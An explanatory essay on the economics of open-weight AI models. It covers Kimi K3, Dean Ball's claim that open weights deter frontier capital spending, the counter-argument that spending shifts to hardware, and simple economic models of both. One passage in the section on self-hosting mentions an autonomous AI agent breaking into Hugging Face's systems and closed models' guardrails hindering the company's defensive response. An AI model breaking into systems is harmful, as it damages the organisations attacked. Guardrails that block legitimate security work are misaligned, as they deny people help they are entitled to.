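# Do open-weight AI models reduce investment in large training runs or shift spending to hardware?

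## Open weights, training runs and the disputed prediction

An open-weight AI model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot AI all publish such models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer or a licensed partner controls, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a paid interface. OpenAI and Google give away smaller models and keep their most capable ones closed. A good open-weight model can take customers from a closed one because the two kinds do much of the same work. Since July 2026, people in the industry have argued openly about how this affects investment. One prediction is that open weights cut the profits that pay for ever larger training runs, the computations that produce new models. Another is that the money moves into hardware, because somebody has to buy the chips that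 run the free models.

### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are numbers set during training. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers as a language model takes in vast amounts of text, until the model can predict text and then generate it. Much of what the model has learned is in the final values, which can be stored in a set of files. These files can be large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

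Anyone with the model's files can run it without sending data to the developer, train it further for a specific purpose, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it or goes bankrupt. The developer cannot take it back. Running it still costs money, and the largest models are expensive to run. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, that K3 does not fit on a single Nvidia DGX B200, a server built for AI work, even after compression to four bits per number. It needs newer systems with more memory.

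Open-weight and open-source models are different, although the press and many companies use the terms interchangeably. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can study or repeat the training. Nathan Lambert helped build one such family of models, OLMo, at the research institute Ai2. Such releases are rare. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference matters for investment because a company that publishes only weights keeps most of the knowledge needed for the next training run. Users can adapt the model they have, but for a much stronger one they must wait until somebody pays for another run.

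Some licenses let a developer publish a model and still earn money from other people's use of it. Kimi K3 has a custom license which, according to Lambert, requires a separate agreement with companies that sell inference (running a finished model to answer requests) once they pass a threshold of $20 million. DeepSeek, by contrast, releases models under the MIT license, which lets anyone sell access to them. Courts have not tested many of these terms.

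### A cost in advance and a cost per request

A developer pays for a training run before the model earns anything, and the cost is the same however many customers the model attracts. Inference costs grow with use, because every request occupies chips and uses electricity. Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models* classifies training as research and development, a fixed expense, and inference as part of the cost of goods sold, which rises with revenue. Conventional software had almost no cost of goods sold, which is one reason intuitions from the software business mislead people about AI.

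A developer recovers the cost of training from its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If each dollar of sales requires 50 cents of computing, Stratechery's illustrative figure, a developer that spent $1 billion on a training run must sell $2 billion worth of access to recover that cost. After that, each dollar of sales leaves 50 cents for salaries, other expenses and the next run. A company that hosts a downloaded model also has inference costs but no training cost to recover, so it can make money at any price above the cost of serving the model.

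Closed developers are also under time pressure. In a June 2026 essay that Willison excerpted, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, wrote that developers recoup a significant fraction of the training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Mozilla's report puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI and Mozilla's own analysts. If both descriptions are right, the lag is about as long as the period in which a closed model recoups much of its training cost, and shortening it to two months would hurt closed developers far more than the small change in time suggests.

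How much this matters depends on the size of the training bill relative to sales. Stratechery argues that frontier developers, those with the most capable models at a given time, learned to charge high prices when training used more of their chips than inference did, because inference revenue had to fund the next run. It expects the inference market to grow much faster than training costs, so a thinner margin on a much larger volume could cover the same bill. A good part of the dispute depends on whether this forecast of demand is right.

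### Kimi K3 and Ball's post

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It was the largest open-weight language model then available. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported a price of $15 per million output tokens (the small units of text that developers use to price their models), compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 came third on one widely used index of model quality, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers. It published the weights on July 27, as promised. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that technology shares, which were already falling, fell further after the announcement.

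On July 17 Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan and now leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, posted six observations about K3 on X. He called it a very good model and doubted that it was cheap to run. In his third observation, which started the quarrel, he wrote that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist" and said he was surprised that self-described accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were so excited about them. He concluded that "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. He thought one probable outcome was that the state would provide AI as a public good, because no private investor could earn a return on it.

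Many readers objected that giving capable AI to everybody is about as accelerating as anything could be. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports Ball's reply that open models speed up adoption about as much as closed ones but slow the advance of the frontier, because a lead that a free competitor soon matches no longer earns back the money spent on it. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, responded that this holds only if one measures speed by model development, and that applying AI to real problems is acceleration too. Chilson is arguing for a different measure of acceleration more than he is rebutting Ball's claim.

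Lambert, a supporter of open models, thought Ball was right about the economics. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3* he wrote that strong open-weight models reduce closed developers' margins and so will slow net investment in AI, though not by enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomed the slowdown because it leaves more time to deal with new capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was less sure of the direction of the effect. In *On Kimi K3* he granted that openness lowers the financial reward for innovation, but he also saw a straightforward case that it speeds up frontier progress by letting everyone build on each other's work.

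The idea predates 2026. In May 2024, jessicata (2024) used a small economic model in the LessWrong post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* to argue that better open models either reduce the incentive to train bigger closed ones or leave it unchanged. K3 made the question financially important because it was an open model close to the best closed ones.

Ball's employer, OpenAI, has an obvious stake because it depends on closed models and, as The Decoder noted, faces growing price pressure from Moonshot and DeepSeek. Chip sellers have the opposite stake, since more capable free models mean more customers for the chips that run them. Forlini (2026) made this point about Nvidia in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Cloud firms such as Microsoft sell computing power, so their business improves as models get cheaper and more people use them, as 心怡 (2026)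 observed in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* on the Chinese news site ifeng.

A week after Ball's post, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, the cloud company CoreWeave and the server maker Dell were among the signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open models. OpenAI signed a little late, and Anthropic did not sign. The positions therefore match commercial interests only roughly. Ball had written warmly about open-source AI in 2024, before he worked for OpenAI. Nvidia has something to lose if he is right, because OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers. Forlini points out, however, that both are trying to rely less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips.

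### Training, computing and use

Ball's post was about capital spending, his clarification was about how fast the frontier advances, and Chilson's answer was about the use of AI in the world. People in this debate switch between these topics, often within a paragraph, and much of the disagreement disappears once the topics are separated.

Frontier training spending is the cost of producing the most capable models, including experiments before the final run. Total computing spending is much broader and includes chips, buildings and power equipment for both training and inference, whoever buys them. *Kimi*, from the venture firm Wing VC, puts capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion. That total does not show how much of the equipment will train models, because the same chips can often be used for training or inference. Lambert suggests that Chinese developers could put a larger share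 of their scarce computing power into training because they had fewer customers to serve.

The spread of AI use depends on how many people and firms use AI, and for how much of their work. Token counts are a poor measure of this. K3 reportedly uses significantly more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach an answer, so a firm that switches from Sol to K3 can increase its token count without getting more done.

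Ball's prediction and the hardware prediction could both come true, as a hypothetical case shows. A bank that pays OpenAI to summarize loan files moves the work to an open-weight model on rented chips. Its use of AI stays the same, and spending on computing may not change much either, since the new model also needs chips. But OpenAI loses its margin on the account, some of which would have helped pay for training. If the lower price then leads the bank to automate its correspondence as well, its AI use and demand for chips both rise, while OpenAI still earns nothing from the bank.

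After Ball's clarification, "decelerationist" therefore means tending to slow the growth of frontier training, regardless of how AI use spreads. Training budgets could rise every year and still be smaller than they would have been without open weights, so rising budgets alone do not refute the claim. Progress also depends on efficiency, not just spending. Moonshot says that changes in design and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computation into capability, and gains of that size can offset a good deal of lost spending.

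### Whose hardware

The hardware prediction is also ambiguous, because "Firms will run AI on their own hardware" can refer to three different groups of buyers.

Businesses that use AI may buy servers and run a downloaded model on them. Control can be a stronger motive than price. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the guardrails of closed American models hindered the company's security team because they did not distinguish its defensive work from an attack. The team instead ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on the company's own infrastructure and worked through more than 17,000 logs without sending them to anyone else. But the industry also uses "self-hosting" to cover hardware that a firm rents for its exclusive use, and Gordon says companies that host open models usually need to rent chips from a cloud provider. In that case, the cloud provider records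 the chip purchase in its accounts, and the user has only a monthly bill.

Inference providers such as Fireworks AI and Together AI sell access to models that they run on chips they own or rent, so their customers need no hardware. The models are often other developers' open-weight ones. These companies let Moonshot, which US export controls keep short of advanced chips, reach users it could not serve itself. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights gives access to computing capacity "that other people have invested in and built up".

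Large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, build their own data centers or have partners build them. They use these to train models and serve customers, and sometimes rent out capacity. Stratechery reports that Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, sell computing capacity to Anthropic. More servers in hospitals and banks, or more chips at Fireworks, would be consistent with Ball's prediction, since neither pays for a frontier training run. More data centers at the large developers would count against it to the extent that the developers use them to train new models.

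## The two arguments, step by step

Ball's post left out most of the reasoning behind its conclusion. Nathan Lambert explained more of it in Interconnects a few days later. He has no closed model to protect, which makes his agreement with Ball on the economics somewhat more credible.

### From a free substitute to a smaller training run

The argument starts with a published model that can do much of what the best closed models do. Any company with enough chips can sell access to it, and none of these companies has training costs to recover. They compete until the price is not far above the cost of running the model. Closed developers must then cut their own prices or lose customers, and either way their gross profit falls. According to Lambert, OpenAI and Anthropic then have less profit to put into future models, and investors put less money into later funding rounds because they expect these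 companies to be worth less in the long run. The next training run is therefore smaller or starts later.

This can happen even if closed developers lose few customers. The technology analyst Nick Patience wrote in October 2026 that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share (*Patience on AI*, 2026). A customer that could move to K3 can use that option to bargain over price when its OpenAI contract comes up for renewal, even if it never moves.

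Lambert welcomes the resulting delay for reasons beyond the extra time it allows. Cheaper models spread AI through the economy, businesses can adapt them to their own work, and power is less concentrated in a few AI companies. He thinks any single company would very likely struggle to control such an important technology safely. But he also wants American companies to keep making the best models, and expects them to because US capital markets are larger and more willing to invest in AI. So he welcomes a moderate slowdown, and would presumably be less happy with a severe one.

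### Whether buyers switch

How well an open model substitutes for a closed one depends on the task. According to Mozilla, either kind is good enough for tasks of less than eight hours. Closed models can also handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, which open models can do only after the usual lag.

In a June 2026 essay for Interconnects, Lambert wrote that the main economic question was whether users would keep paying high-margin prices for the top closed models. He thought they would for coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision. He said he would pay $2,000 a month for the ones he uses. He also expected closed developers to keep their best models off their paid interfaces for a while, both to make copying harder and to save scarce computing power for products with higher margins. K3 seems to have made him less confident that users would keep paying such high prices.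 In July he wrote that strong open models "massively reduce the margin potential" of closed developers.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) presents Ball with a dilemma. If customers keep paying for frontier capabilities, free substitutes pose little threat. If they switch, they have decided that the premium was not worth paying. Stout concludes that Ball cannot plausibly hold both that the frontier remains valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it.

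Both can be true if copying is quick, as Ball's clarification assumed. A capability can stay valuable to the economy for years after its developer can no longer charge a high price for it, because customers who are not in a hurry will wait for a copy. Stout is right that this is ordinary competition, but it can leave nobody with enough income to pay for the next advance.

Another objection is that customers pay for more than the model. The blog post *Open-source communism* compares model weights to programming languages, which Google and Microsoft gave away without any trouble raising capital, because the value lay in the tools and software built around them. It predicts that American developers will win on integrations and developer tools as the models themselves become more alike. Stratechery offers some support for this, noting that users of Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of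 Anthropic and OpenAI, tend to stay with the one they started with. The comparison with languages is weaker on cost. A programming language costs very little next to a frontier training run, and Google could pay for one out of its advertising business, while Anthropic has no such business.

### How far prices can fall

The seller of a closed model may keep some profit even if buyers treat that model as interchangeable with an open-weight one. In a commodity market, as Stratechery explains, all suppliers charge about the same price, which settles near the running cost of the most expensive supplier whose output buyers still need. Suppliers with lower costs earn the difference.

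According to Stratechery, Anthropic and OpenAI probably have among the lowest costs for a given quality of answer. They serve many customers at once, which keeps their chips busy, and they have usually had months to optimize a level of capability before anyone else reaches it. Their models may also need fewer tokens. K3's list price for output is half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 uses more tokens, which can cancel that advantage. In a post reproduced by onusoz (2026), Ball also called K3 "very token hungry", which is in tension with his claim that such models undercut the frontier.

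The discounts vary widely. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a typical mix of input and output. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was roughly 90 percent cheaper. A developer with a wide margin would have little reason to worry about a 15 percent discount but would have to worry about a 90 percent one wherever the cheaper model was good enough.

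A shortage of computing power also keeps prices high. Stratechery argues that Anthropic and OpenAI charge far more than they would if chip supply met demand, and that Chinese models look cheap largely because of this. If that is right, much of the fall in margins has yet to happen, and new data centers will cause it as much as open weights will. Open weights would still affect how far margins fall once the shortage ends.

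However, a low running cost does not guarantee that a closed developer can cover its training bill. Its running cost has to be far enough below its rivals', over enough sales, to cover a training run that the rivals did not pay for.

### What lower margins do to investment

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, doubted that lower margins reduce the appetite for capital spending. Google and Meta are the strongest examples for his view. Lambert describes their cash flows as the largest in the history of business, and both trailed Moonshot on model quality when K3 came out. They can pay for training with advertising revenue whatever the price of a token, and being overtaken by a small start-up is at least as likely to increase their spending as to reduce it. Thin margins can also make a lead more valuable. If Stratechery is right that the frontier developer also has the lowest costs in every older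 market, a company that stops investing loses its position in those cheaper markets as well as at the frontier.

But OpenAI and Anthropic may want bigger training runs as much as ever and still fail to finance them, because they depend on outside investors who care about future profits. Jang's doubt therefore applies better to companies with another source of income. If he is right about those companies and Lambert is right about the others, open weights would change who trains frontier models more than the total amount of training.

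Other participants claimed that AI investment is already close to a physical and financial ceiling, which would leave little investment for open weights to deter. The blog post *Will open source pop the AI bubble?* lists some of the limits, including how much capital the industry can use productively and a shortage of grid connections, which pushes data-center operators toward generating their own power. If a developer cannot get more chips or electricity this year at any price, a slightly lower margin will not make it build less, though it might bid less for the same chips.

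If the binding limit is financial, however, Ball's case is stronger. Lenders decide how much to lend by looking at expected profits, so if open models reduce those profits, developers can borrow less. Thezvi reported in *AI #179 Part 2* that in late July Nvidia was in talks to provide a $250 billion backstop for an OpenAI data center project in southern Ohio. A backstop is a promise to cover losses if the borrower cannot pay, and it lets lenders offer cheaper terms. The whole project could cost more than $500 billion, including $350 billion for Nvidia's own chips. Nvidia's shares fell 5 percent on the news, which thezvi considered foolish because Nvidia can sell this kind of insurance at a profit. Still, a developer that turns to its chip supplier for a guarantee is probably near the limit of what it can borrow cheaply alone.

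### From cheaper tokens to more chips

The hardware argument starts from the same published model and the same fall in price. When tokens get cheaper, firms use AI for work that was previously too expensive to automate. Generating more tokens requires more chips, which whoever runs the models must buy or rent. Money that would have become a closed developer's margin now pays for hardware.

The need for chips is the least controversial part. Livewire Markets' *The great open source AI acceleration* points out that a token from an open-weight model takes the same computation as one from a closed model of similar size and design. Moonshot's shortage of capacity after the K3 announcement illustrates this need.

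The link between price and use has some anecdotal support. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase kept its AI costs flat while its token use grew exponentially. The legal AI company Harvey further trained Moonshot's earlier Kimi 2.6 and ran it on 100 tasks from a legal benchmark. The model fully passed 15 percent of the tasks at a total cost of $84, while Anthropic's Opus passed 14 percent at a cost of $954. At those prices, Harvey could do about eleven times as much work for the same money. However, companies that publicize their savings may not be typical, and a law firm with a fixed number of contracts to review has no reason to do more reviewing because the price falls.

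The effect on chip demand also depends on why the price fell. Livewire Markets estimates that closed frontier models have historically had gross margins of 80 to 95 percent. At an 80 percent margin, 20 cents of each dollar of sales goes to computing. An inference provider with a thin margin spends most of that dollar on computing, so a customer that switches to one and keeps its budget constant, as Coinbase did, can increase spending on hardware several times over. When the price falls because margins shrink, even a small rise in use increases demand for chips.

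A price can also fall because a model needs less computing for each answer. Usage must then grow just to keep chip demand the same. Patience reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. An office that moves its work from rented servers to two of these computers buys hardware but probably reduces demand for data centers.

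Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* takes the hardware argument furthest by predicting that open models will absorb most of the money and computing power the world spends on AI. Even if that happens, frontier training could be a very small part of the total.

Rohit Krishnan, an essayist, argued that the larger market may draw more capital to the frontier. Investors care about total expected profit, and a small margin on a huge market can be worth more than a large margin on a small one. Ball made a similar argument in June, in the essay that Willison excerpted. Objecting to government limits on who could use frontier models, he wrote that the AI buildout rests on the assumption of a functionally global market, since nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve a hundred companies. If capital spending follows the expected size of the market, anything that enlarges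 the market should increase spending.

Krishnan's effect depends on the extra customers eventually buying from frontier developers, and Lambert's June essay gives a reason to doubt that they will. He expects the businesses around open models to be worth far more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic, but he expects the revenue to be spread over many companies, with competition keeping their prices low. He also expects a typical firm to choose an open model that is good enough for a task and keep it, because setting up a replacement is expensive. Such a firm adds to the AI market for years without ever paying for a frontier model. Krishnan's effect is more plausible for firms that start with a cheap model, find uses for it, and then want a better one for their hardest work.

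### Inference chips and training chips

Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, said that open weights both reduce the money for frontier training and increase demand for hardware to run models. He added that inference compute and training compute are only partly interchangeable. If they were fully interchangeable, the hardware boom might make up for the lost training budgets.

Pretraining a frontier model requires a very large number of chips that constantly exchange results over fast connections, usually for weeks. Inference is much easier to divide up because one server, or a small group, can answer a request without exchanging data with the others, so inference providers can spread their hardware over many sites. Ten thousand hospitals with one server each may own as many chips as a frontier developer, but nobody could readily use them for a frontier pretraining run. A cloud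 company with the same number of chips in one well-connected data center could rent them to a developer for training next month.

Newer training methods make training and inference compute more alike. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, which is inference, and the developer trains it on the results. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference depend on whether developers use it to train models or to serve customers. In the first case, chips built for inference can contribute to frontier progress. If developers instead get better results by letting finished models compute for longer on each request, Ord expects open-weight models to become somewhat less important. The models would still be free to download, but running them would make up more of the total cost.

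While chips are scarce, serving open-weight models also competes with training new ones. Anthropic cannot train its next model on a chip that an inference provider has rented to serve K3, and heavy demand from hosts raises the price for everyone. Over several years the effect could reverse, if higher sales pay for more chip factories and better designs. The hardware argument can therefore be correct about spending even if frontier training gets more expensive for a time.

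### Compute owners as patrons

Andreas Kirsch, a machine learning researcher, argued that profit moves to the owners of compute, who then choose what research to fund. If he is right, those owners could fund training with the money that closed developers lose.

The newsletter A Letter a Day describes Nvidia's $26 billion investment in open-weight research as a defense of its position in hardware, on the grounds that money closed developers keep as profit is not spent on chips. thezvi, less kindly, writes that much of the technology industry wants somebody to commoditize its complements, which means lowering the price of the products customers buy alongside its own and making them interchangeable. *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling* (Gryc, 2026) argues that the economics of frontier models favor companies that own infrastructure, and that Anthropic is the most exposed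 because it mainly sells models.

These companies pay for research for their own reasons, which only sometimes include advancing the frontier. For Nvidia, a free model six months behind the best one may create demand for chips at much lower cost than a new frontier run, particularly if AMD's or Google's chips can run it too and Nvidia has to share the benefit. But Nvidia was also willing to discuss guaranteeing half the cost of OpenAI's data center, because one frontier developer can order hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The Ohio project is a fair example of Kirsch's point, since a chip seller will have helped decide which developer gets to build if the deal goes through.

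Amazon and Google have mixed interests. As cloud companies, they gain when cheap models are used more widely, but Anthropic is the main customer for the AI chips they design, according to thezvi. If Anthropic were weakened, they would lose some of the hardware revenue that is supposed to replace Anthropic's research budget.

### Published models as material for rivals

A published model competes for closed developers' customers, but other developers can also build on it. Zvi Mowshowitz weighed this second effect against the loss of financial reward. He accepted that the loss would probably outweigh it if every frontier developer had to publish its models, and was more certain that open releases help others catch up.

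For example, the coding company Cursor trained its Composer model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Tunguz reports. Thinking Machines, an American start-up with its own open-weight model, relies on Chinese models to get reinforcement learning started, according to Stratechery. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its successes, so it has to be good enough to succeed sometimes at the start.

Sharing could also make each new model cheaper. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, notes that most of the computing power behind a leading model goes into research and development rather than the final training run. Where all the leading companies publish, as in China, each can skip some experiments that another has already run. Lambert thinks this may let Chinese developers keep going longer than outsiders expect. Some of the saving comes from published papers, so it would remain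 even if companies kept their weights secret. For instance, K3's method for handling long texts resembles Gated DeltaNet, a design that researchers introduced in late 2024.

Tunguz argues more broadly that competition speeds everyone up. When closed models pull ahead, open-model developers copy them, and the leading labs have to improve again to justify their prices. He cites a 50 percent cut in OpenAI's inference costs as an example. That cut makes existing capabilities cheaper, but it does not show that more capable models arrive sooner.

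Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that people can currently use open-weight models but cannot improve on them the way a frontier lab can. It estimates that closed models are about six months ahead, as they have been for several years. Cursor and Harvey made an existing model better at particular work, which is much easier than building a more capable general model.

Lambert also thinks that catching up costs less than inventing the next method. If so, published models help followers more than leaders, and they first narrow the gap between the two. Closed developers then have fewer months to charge high prices, which adds to the pressure Ball described. Published models would speed up the frontier as well only if the followers overtook the leaders, or if the leaders gained more from the followers' published work than they lost in sales.

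## Economic models of the two effects

The price a closed developer can charge depends on how much better its model is than the free one. Jessica Taylor (jessicata on LessWrong) built the 2024 model of training incentives on this idea. Her model covers Ball's side of the argument but can't represent the hardware prediction, because it holds the number of customers fixed. Adding the demand function that Rohit Krishnan used in the 2026 debate lets it cover that prediction too.

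### A closed model priced against a free one

Let f(x) be the value in dollars, per customer per day, of a model that cost x to train. All customers are alike, and only one company sells a closed model. The best open model cost x to train, and anyone can use it for free. The company trains a better model at cost z. A customer who can have f(x) for nothing will pay at most f(z) − f(x) for the closed model. With n customers over m days, the company's revenue is therefore

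nm(f(z) − f(x)).

Suppose the company has 10 million customers and 200 days before its model is out of date. The open model is worth $3 a day to each customer and the closed one $5. The company can charge the $2 difference and takes in $4 billion, so a $3 billion training run leaves it with $1 billion. If the open model is worth $4 instead, the company can charge only $1 a day. It then takes in $2 billion and loses $1 billion on the run, so it would not start the run if it expected this.

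Taylor leaves out the cost of running the models. Including it changes little if both models cost the same to run, because customers bear that cost either way and the closed company's margin is still f(z) − f(x). If the closed model is cheaper to run, which is likely according to Stratechery, the saving adds to the margin.

The result is different for a company that already sells a model better than the open one and is considering an upgrade. Say its current model, trained at cost y, is worth $4.50 a day. Upgrading to the $5 model raises the price it can charge by f(z) − f(y), or 50 cents, which brings in an extra $1 billion over 200 days. The open model doesn't change this gain, because it reduces revenue equally with and without the upgrade. If the open model is worth $4 rather than $3, the company loses $2 billion in revenue whether or not it upgrades, but a $900 million upgrade still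 brings in more than it costs.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also contains a neutral result, in this case for spending on safety. In its model, open-weight AI gives customers a better alternative when they negotiate with their provider but does not change the level of safety investment.

The upgrade is worth less to the company if the open model is about to overtake its current one. Suppose the open model is worth $3 for the first 100 days and $4.75 for the last 100. Without the upgrade, the company earns nothing in the second half, because its $4.50 model is then worse than the free one. With the upgrade, it can charge 25 cents. The upgrade therefore adds 50 cents a day for 100 days and 25 cents a day for another 100, or $750 million in total, and no longer covers its $900 million cost.

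This is probably the usual situation today, because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. In Taylor's formula, a better open model can't increase the incentive to train.

Under the formula, a company choosing z should raise its budget until the last dollar of training brings in just one more dollar of revenue. The open model subtracts the same amount from revenue whatever the company spends, so the best budget stays the same as the open model improves. Once the whole run becomes unprofitable, the best budget drops to zero. The gradually smaller training runs in Ball's and Lambert's argument need a further cause, such as investors who put in less money when expected profits fall.

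### Rivals, governments and confident founders

Taylor assumed a single closed seller to keep the model simple. Two companies with equally good closed models would undercut each other until the price reached zero, or the running cost in a more realistic version. Real developers avoid this partly because their models differ, with one better at programming, for example. Competition between closed developers matters for Ball's claim because a free model would remove less margin if OpenAI and Anthropic already hold each other's prices down.

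Most of the replies on LessWrong were about motives other than profit. One commenter imagined a lab that cares at least a little about not advancing the frontier as fast as possible. It might aim to be just slightly better than the best open model, so every open release would lead it to advance further. This argument holds only if the lab's reluctance grows faster than its lead. If the reluctance were proportional to the lead, it would have the same effect as scaling down revenue, which is also proportional to the lead, and Taylor's conclusion would still hold.

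Another commenter gave an example based on prestige, in which Alice wants AI to slow down but also wants to own the best open model, so she brings her next release forward when Bob publishes a great one. Someone else pointed out that successful start-up founders are unusually confident. News that training will be hard to profit from may take years to discourage them, and meanwhile a strong open model gives them a reason to hurry. The slowdown would then still happen, but later.

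The reply about governments is the most serious challenge to the model. A government that thinks it is hopelessly behind may decide to spend on protecting itself from other countries' AI. If its researchers can learn from a good open model and nearly catch up, joining the race looks worthwhile. Open models also help a lagging company catch up, but they make its product less profitable, and a government has much less reason to care about profit. It may care mostly about being the first to gain a decisive lead. Open weights could then reduce private training budgets and raise public ones, which fits Ball's guess that the state would end up providing AI.

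### Letting use grow when the price falls

Krishnan's function relates the use of AI to its capability and price:

Q = αC^η − βP

Q is the amount of use, C is capability and P is price. The constants α and η set how strongly capability raises use, and β is the amount of use lost when the price rises by one unit.

In an invented example of this function, αC^η is 350, β is 50, and each unit of use requires 1 unit of spending on hardware. At a price of 5, people use 100 units and spend 500, of which 100 goes to hardware and 400 is available for training. If somebody then publishes an equally capable model, the companies that host it compete until the price equals the running cost of 1. Use rises to 300 units and customers spend 300, all of which goes to hardware, leaving nothing for training. The table adds two variations, one in which the price falls only to 3 and one in which extra demand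 for chips doubles the running cost.

| | Closed model only | Price falls partway | Price falls to running cost | Price falls to a higher running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Running cost per unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Use | 100 | 200 | 300 | 250 |
| Customer spending | 500 | 600 | 300 | 500 |
| Hardware cost | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Margin available for training | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

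When the price falls to 1, both predictions hold, because spending on hardware triples and the money for training disappears. Only half of the lost margin, 200, moves into hardware, and customers keep the other half. If chips are scarce and the running cost rises to 2, customers spend the same 500 as before and all of it goes to hardware. Scarce chips also make any remaining training run more expensive.

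A moderate fall in price does less damage. At a price of 3, use and hardware spending both double, and the training margin is still 400. With unlimited chips, a closed developer should have cut its price even without pressure from open models. But a developer that could serve only 100 units would charge 5, the price at which people want exactly 100. High prices caused by a chip shortage can therefore fall somewhat without reducing the margin, provided new data centers let use grow.

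Even then, the developer has less reason to spend money on training, though it has as much to spend as before. Each extra unit of use that a better model attracts brings the developer a profit of 4 when the price is 5, but only 2 when the price is 3.

This example can also illustrate Krishnan's claim that a larger market can draw more capital to the frontier. At a price of 2 and a running cost of 1, a developer would have to sell 400 units to earn its old margin of 400, but people would use only 250. If better models raised αC^η from 350 to 500, use at that price would reach 400, and the developer would recover its old margin if it made every sale itself. Growth on that scale is plausible in a young market. Without open weights, however, the same growth at a price of 5 would have earned the developer 1,000. Open weights would therefore still have reduced the training margin, even though the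 developer's accounts showed no fall.

Krishnan's function has only one price and one level of capability, so it doesn't account for a developer selling a better model at a higher price. Suppose that after the price of ordinary use falls to 1, a closed developer still sells 50 units of its best model at 5. It keeps a margin of 200, half the original amount. In practice, the margin it can keep depends on its lead, which Taylor's formula describes but Krishnan's function omits.

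### Why a developer would publish

Several academic papers model openness in more detail, but most are about why a developer would publish a model or what happens if a government requires publication. Three of these papers take the quality of the current model as given and have no training budget that could grow or shrink.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study an incumbent developer, a competitor that arrives later, and a deployer, which is a company that adapts a model for its own users. In the first period, the incumbent chooses a license fee and how open to make its model. The deployer then decides how much work to put into adapting it, and the users decide how much to use the result. In the second period, the competitor offers an alternative, both developers announce their terms, and the deployer picks a model and adapts it.

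Openness helps the incumbent at first by making adaptation cheaper, which increases use. Later it helps the competitor, because the deployer can reuse much of what the incumbent published. Working with the incumbent's model also gives the deployer experience that is useful only with that model. When this experience is worth little, the incumbent opens its model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. When it is worth more, the incumbent restricts openness to keep the deployer. When it is worth a lot, the incumbent can again be more open, and it lowers its fee to encourage early use.

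Xu and colleagues then show how a rule requiring full openness can backfire. An incumbent that was charging a low fee to build loyalty can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises the fee while it still can. The deployer may then do less adaptation despite the greater openness. They call this an openness trap when the early loss to society exceeds the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave out research spending, so their analysis does not capture Ball's concern that lost fee income would affect the next model.

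*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between a regulator, a generalist that owns a base model, and a specialist that can improve it. The generalist has already paid for the base model when the game begins. The regulator moves first, announcing how open a model must be to count as open source and the penalty for a less open one. The generalist and the specialist then bargain over how to divide their revenue. After that, the generalist chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

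The better the base model, the more the generalist prefers to keep it closed, because it can earn good money without the specialist's improvements. It tends to open weaker models partway so that others will improve them. Google's choice of models to publish fits this pattern, but Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 fits it less well. Moonshot's shortage of chips may explain the difference, because a company that cannot serve more customers loses little by letting others serve them.

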